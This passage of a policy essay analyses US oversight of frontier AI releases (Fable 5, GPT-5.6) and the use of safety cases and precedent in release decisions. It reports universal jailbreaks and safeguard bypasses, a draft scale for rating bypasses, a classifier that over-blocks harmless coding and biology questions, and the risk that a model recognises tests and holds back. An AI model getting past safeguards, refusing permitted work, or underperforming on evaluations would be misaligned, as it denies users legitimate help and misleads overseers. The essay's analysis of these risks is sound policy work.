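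Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which dropped the licence requirement only for organisations on an attached list. This suggests that officials cared at least as much about who could use a model as about how well its safeguards worked.

Commerce also did not explain how the order fit with its own precedents. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, as long as the provider did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website in June. Anthropic's customers also use its models remotely and never receive the weights. A court in this position would have to distinguish the earlier decisions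 or overrule them. Commerce could argue that AI is different because people can use a model's answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. According to the Harvard analysis, this argument is doubtful because export rules already exclude some software that people could reverse engineer with great effort.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Mayer Brown warned that if the government now treats AI models as controlled technology, the precedent could apply to any company that sells AI through the cloud. It also said the order could be read more narrowly, as showing that Commerce was concerned only with these models' offensive abilities.

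### The settlement as a source of rules

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one technique, so it does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist others. When the classifier blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding work more often than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, in *The Batch*, reports user complaints about restricted coding tasks and about basic biology questions that the model would no longer answer.

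Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials could test both the model and its safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick's letter also recorded an agreement to look for security risks, notify the government of malicious activity and collaborate on future releases. These commitments would make a useful rule because they move the review earlier, when stopping a release disrupts nobody's work. But they bind only Anthropic, and the company decides which of its models advance the frontier enough to qualify. Anthropic asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

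The most detailed proposal is a scale for rating bypasses, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an early version at the beginning of July. The Anthropic draft scores a bypass on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
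- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (information only) to 4 (critical). Assessors may raise the level if the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. If a bypass gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer, the scoring stops and the level is 0.

Anthropic said weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, so the finding would probably have scored 0 on the scale. Yet Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the bypass, and the government kept the model offline until it had done so. The settlement therefore supports two conflicting rules. A regulator could cite the classifier as a precedent for requiring that even a minor bypass be fixed before a model returns, while a developer could cite the scale as a reason to leave the model running.

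The first question on the scale measures marginal risk against a baseline that changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to find the flaw then would have scored highly, but it would score 0 today "because the baseline moved".

The lower score makes sense in this example because every scanner now detects the flaw and defenders know to fix it. But the score would also fall if a rival released a model that finds flaws nobody can yet fix, even though everyone would then be in more danger. A second score, measured against the tools available on a fixed date, would reveal this, as fixed baselines do for marginal risk.

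CNAS proposes a similar scale, which also accounts for whether dangerous content is already available. The main difference is that CAISI and the NSA would do the scoring, reproducing each reported bypass and trying it on models from across the industry. A developer could then no longer choose which models its own is compared with, and officials could cite the results when explaining a decision.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

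OpenAI was preparing its next release while Fable 5 was offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the company had been working with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the Fable order cannot be the only cause of what followed. Techopedia reports that Lutnick warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without approval.

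On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it did so at the government's request, but objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default" and hoped instead for "a repeatable process". CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the UK's AI Security Institute had also found universal jailbreaks for the model's cyber abilities within hours, and OpenAI said it had fixed them before the public release.

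OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, saying that the government had approved the release. The White House denied this. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. If that is right, there was no government decision to cite as a precedent. But companies had just seen what could happen to a model that officials objected to. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The order's framework is voluntary, but the Fable 5 case gives companies a strong reason to take part.

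Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He expected the next review to be "much smoother" because the company now understood the process. This experience gives OpenAI a precedent that competitors new to the review process lack.

### Whether like models were treated alike

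The public record allows a rough comparison of how the government handled models released between April and July:

| Model | Evidence about its abilities and safeguards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Close to Mythos Preview in cyber ability; universal jailbreak found within six hours | Public release in April |
| Fable 5 | Built on the most capable cyber model; Amazon reported a bypass | Offline from 12 June to 1 July |
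| GPT-5.6 Sol | Competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking test; universal jailbreaks found, then fixed | Limited preview for 13 days, then public release |
| Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 | Some months behind the leading models | Public release in July |

GPT-5.5 is the most awkward case for the government. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described it as only slightly worse at carrying out a cyberattack than Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic was then withholding from the public. Officials could justify treating GPT-5.5 differently by saying that Mythos 5 is more capable than the preview, or that nobody had brought them a comparable warning about GPT-5.5. Either might be a good reason, but the official who told Axios about the bar did not say which version of Mythos had set it. Even if the two models were alike, officials may have been too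 lenient with GPT-5.5, and fairness would not require them to repeat that mistake.

The government treated Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 more similarly than its procedures suggest. Each company spent about two or three weeks in talks, changed something and then released its model widely. The timing still matters, because developers lost access to Fable 5 in the middle of automated work, whereas most of OpenAI's customers had not yet begun to use GPT-5.6.

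SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fit the explanation that only models near Mythos's level need review. Chinese models are harder to fit into any such scheme. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the American leaders in July, but an American export order cannot keep a Chinese company's model from foreign users.

On 4 August leading AI companies agreed to the voluntary framework that the executive order had called for. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, and leaves out models with downloadable weights. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a source who said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. If the reported scope is right, the framework could treat two models with the same dangerous ability differently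 because of how their developers distribute them, even though nobody can recall published weights.

The government has kept the framework secret. Large companies have read it, but most open-source developers have not, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and groups on both left and right want it published. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New … Licensing System*, wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could see it. Officials have some reason to keep it secret, because a full account of the cyber tests could help attackers or let developers train models to score below the threshold. But they could withhold the tests and still publish a short notice of each decision, stating the kind of risk, the models used for comparison and what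 the developer changed. A small developer could then tell whether its model resembled Fable 5 in the ways that mattered to the government.

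## Safety cases: arguing from the new model's own evidence

If a developer can show from its new model's own test results that the model is safe enough to release, it has less need to ask whether the model resembles Fable 5. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release for a stated use. The developer starts with a top claim, such as "this model is safe enough to offer to the public", breaks it into narrower claims and supports each with evidence. The developer can still use comparisons with earlier models in the argument, but has to write them down and defend them.

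### From nuclear plants to frontier models

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Britain formally introduced it for nuclear power in 1965. In many other industries, companies showed that a product was safe by following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not make companies examine the safety of the whole system. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the firm Adelard worked out how to write down the argument itself. In one common format, a claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

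Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to frontier models in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They divide a safety case into its scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and want readers to assume that a system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Their sketch for a current model uses an inability argument, that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The sketch treats a risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without such an event to show from experience alone that the risk is below this threshold, so it has to argue from what the model can and cannot do.

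Buhl and colleagues argue that a company must show that it followed its own safety framework and also explain why a model below the framework's capability thresholds is safe enough.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Most safety cases for AI concern release, when the developer tests a finished model and argues that it found nothing dangerous. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe by reducing its dangers at every stage of design, and the final tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards early, record what they did about each one from training to retirement, and name who accepted the remaining risk. This gives developers less opportunity to put the argument together after they have decided to release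 the model.

### Comparison inside a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and proposes four reusable patterns of argument, two of which rely heavily on comparison.

The marginal-risk pattern is for tasks with no known right answer. The developer claims that its system is at least as safe as a comparator, which might be another model or a human process. It must justify the choice of comparator, analyse the differences between the two, and show with a stated level of confidence that any shortfall in safety is within a tolerance δ.

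The other pattern covers successive versions. The developer argues that an updated system is still acceptably safe because the update followed a set procedure, monitoring results are within preset limits, and tests found "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version or another system. The last condition is weak if the tests are small, because a small test can miss a real decline. Suppose a model resists 95% of jailbreak attempts, each update lowers this by one percentage point, and the developer tests every version with 500 attempts. A drop has to reach nearly 3 points to be statistically significant, so most of these updates would pass. After ten updates, the model would resist only 85%. The marginal-risk pattern is better in this respect because the developer has to show that the decline is small, so a test too small to show this weakens the developer's case.

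Lee and colleagues applied the marginal-risk pattern to a pilot system for government tenders. Two people normally score each bid, and the pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o. The model received the bid and the scoring rules but no training on past decisions, since that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for human-AI pairs. The researchers concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI reviewer.

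The trial supports the narrower conclusion that the AI agreed with a human about as often as a second human did. If the AI and the human favour the same bad bids, they will agree and both be wrong. The difference of 0.2 points is less than half a tender in 200. If each tender counts as one independent test, the AI pairs' true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 points lower to 3.1 points higher than the human pairs'. Agreement on ordinary bids also doesn't show what GPT-4o would do if a supplier hid instructions to the AI in its bid, a danger that two human reviewers do not face.

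The researchers also misapplied their tolerance of 5%. They defined it as a limit on the difference between the two rates, but then compared it with the AI pairs' rate of 2.8%. As a limit on the difference, it would have allowed inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%. Readers can find this mistake because the safety case sets out the claim, the tolerance and the figures, rather than just stating that the AI was as reliable as a person.

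### One claim, two arguments

A company that wants to claim that a new model "adds no serious cyber risk" must first say what this means. It might mean that, when offered through the company's own servers, the model is very unlikely to enable an attack on a well-defended system that the attacker could not have carried out with the tools available on 1 January 2026. The word "adds" makes any version of the claim a comparison, but the company can argue for it with or without relying on an earlier model.

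| | Comparison with an earlier model | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower claims | The earlier model added no serious cyber risk; the new one is no better at attacks; its safeguards are no weaker; people will use it in the same way | The new model cannot carry out the hard steps of a serious attack, or its safeguards reliably stop people from using it to do so |
| Evidence | The earlier model's assessment and record; both models' scores on the same tests | Experts' attempts to attack realistic targets with the model's refusals removed; outsiders' attempts to get past the safeguards |
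| Main assumption | The company has found every difference that matters, and was right about the earlier model | The testers got as much out of the model as a real attacker could |
| What would defeat it | A new ability that the shared tests do not measure; undetected misuse of the earlier model; a new tool or a much lower price | A better way of prompting the model; signs that it held back because it recognised the tests; a jailbreak that works on dangerous requests |

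Comparing the new model with an earlier one takes less work, and it is a good argument if little has changed and the earlier model was examined properly. But any mistake in the old assessment carries over to the new one. Lee and colleagues found that developers often use a comparator without stating how well its safety had been established, as DePuy did with its hip implants.

Direct evidence can also be weak. If experts make 60 independent attempts at an attack and all of them fail, the model's true success rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, a criminal who made 100 attempts would have more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The company needs to explain why the experts' attempts failed. The failures are much stronger evidence if they all happened because the model could not do one necessary step, even with better tools. Feakins and colleagues found that an earlier template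 lacked this kind of explanation and attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks.

Using both arguments helps less if they share a weakness. For example, if the model recognises tests, both its score relative to the earlier model and the experts' findings about its abilities could be misleading. The company can sensibly use comparison for parts that have not changed, such as a system for checking customers' identities, and direct evidence for whatever is new. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can carry out serious attacks, the company has to rely on the claim about safeguards.

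### Criticisms and replies

In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, found that the aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and missed the main dangers. The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote and approved the safety case had decided in advance, from that record, that the aircraft was safe.

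In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, the judge who led the inquiry said the Ministry of Defence had left the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it. About 40% of the risks remained unresolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He found that military safety cases in general tended to be written to show that equipment was safe, rather than to find out what might make it unsafe.

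Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term only for an argument for why a system is safe. Someone asked to write such an argument has a reason to look for favourable evidence, and this confirmation bias is among her objections (Hawkins 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to keep the bias out.

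Defenders answer that confirmation bias is not unique to safety cases. A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list wrote in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment whether or not the rules require a safety case, and that he saw no systematic bias, though this is one person's impression. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, reject the criticism that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they take confirmation bias seriously. Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, and have the people who operate the equipment help write them. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases.

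Another problem is that there is no agreed list of the dangers from frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard in itself, or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. A developer can argue convincingly about every hazard on its list and still miss an important one. Buhl and colleagues reply that fixed rules would do worse, because regulators don't yet know which rules would make these systems safe, whereas a safety case lets developers change their methods as knowledge improves. That flexibility is useful only if reviewers can recognise a weak argument and have the power to reject it. Buhl and colleagues concede that inadequate safety cases would sometimes pass.

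Templates could make safety cases easier to write and review, but they can also turn them into forms to fill in. Haddon-Cave found military safety cases so repetitive that consultants had sometimes given the job of writing them to secretaries. A popular template also becomes a precedent. If its argument has a gap, as the cyber template's did, every safety case copied from it will have the same gap. Lee and colleagues defend reuse, arguing that AI changes too quickly, and too few people have experience of safety cases, for each team to start from scratch. Engineers have published little about whether they reuse templates successfully, so it is hard to tell how often copying goes wrong.

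The evidence that safety cases are worth their cost is also poor. Habli and colleagues found mostly interviews and accounts of individual projects, with little systematic comparison against other ways of spending the same money. Practitioners generally think the method works, but to judge whether it is worth the cost, they would also have to know what the alternatives would have achieved. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* warns of a "paperwork culture" in which staff spend their time arguing that a system is safe instead of making it safe. Buhl and colleagues expect the added cost to be modest for developers that already manage risk well, since most of the work is testing they should be doing anyway. This argument is plausible for the few most capable models, where an overlooked danger could cost far more than the paperwork, but weaker for a minor update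 to a small model.

### Rules for using precedent in a safety case

Developers will keep using comparisons because they save so much work, but a few rules would make them safer. The developer should list every known difference between the new model and the old one, including tools, users, price and safeguards, and explain why none of them undermines the claim. The marginal-risk pattern already requires an analysis of differences. Reviewers can also add to a written list, which matters because the developer may have missed the most important difference.

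The baseline should stay fixed across versions. Lee and colleagues require developers to declare what they are comparing a system with, but their pattern for successive versions allows a new baseline each time, so risk can creep up from one version to the next. A fixed baseline would almost certainly reveal the ten-point fall in the jailbreak example.

Every safety case should also expire. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year's expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer must write a new safety case, which could happen after only four months if progress is faster than expected. Adding a fixed expiry date would also be useful, because the way people use a model can change even if its abilities do not.

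Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers who developed the method, warned that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skills to challenge it. Haddon-Cave repeated the warning in his speech. Appointing a critic would help, and so would recording in the safety case who disagreed, with which claim, and how the decision-maker answered. The officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know that engineers still opposed it. A tester's note that a model seems "slightly off" may not justify stopping a release, but the person who signs the approval should have to read it.

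Finally, an incident that disproves a claim should reopen every approval that relied on it. The EU code does part of this when a reference model loses its status. Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of safety cases that would let overseers trace changes between versions. The registry could also record which safety cases depend on which earlier findings, so that reviewers could find all the affected cases after a failure.
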